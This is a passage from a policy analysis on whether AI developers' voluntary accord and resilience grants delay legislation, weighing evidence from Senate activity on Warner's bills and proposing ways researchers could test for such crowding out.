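Legislators could plausibly see the accord as a substitute for Warner's bill because both deal with developers' own conduct. This is especially plausible because people in the survey experiments found promises most reassuring when a whole industry joined. Resilience grants are a less obvious substitute because they pay for other things.

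Evidence that the accord delayed a law would therefore not show that the grants did. In the reports on the September debates, no legislator gave a company's grants as a reason to wait. Grants could still make a developer's promises more convincing, but that would need separate evidence.

By 1 October the Senate had passed another of Warner's bills, on cybersecurity in health care, according to Belmore. AI companies were already offering free or subsidised help with cyber defence, but this had evidently not persuaded senators that public action was unnecessary. The bill is limited evidence that voluntary efforts do not crowd out legislation. It still has to pass the House, it may have been uncontroversial for reasons unrelated to AI, and voluntary efforts may still have crowded out legislation in other areas.

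Researchers could check whether legislators became less likely to sponsor AI bills after organisations in their districts received grants from AI developers or their foundations. They would need to compare the same legislators over time, as Bertrand and colleagues did with districts. They could also search hearings and floor speeches for legislators who cite the grants as a reason not to regulate. Finding several such legislators would be much better evidence of delay than Congress not having passed a law yet.
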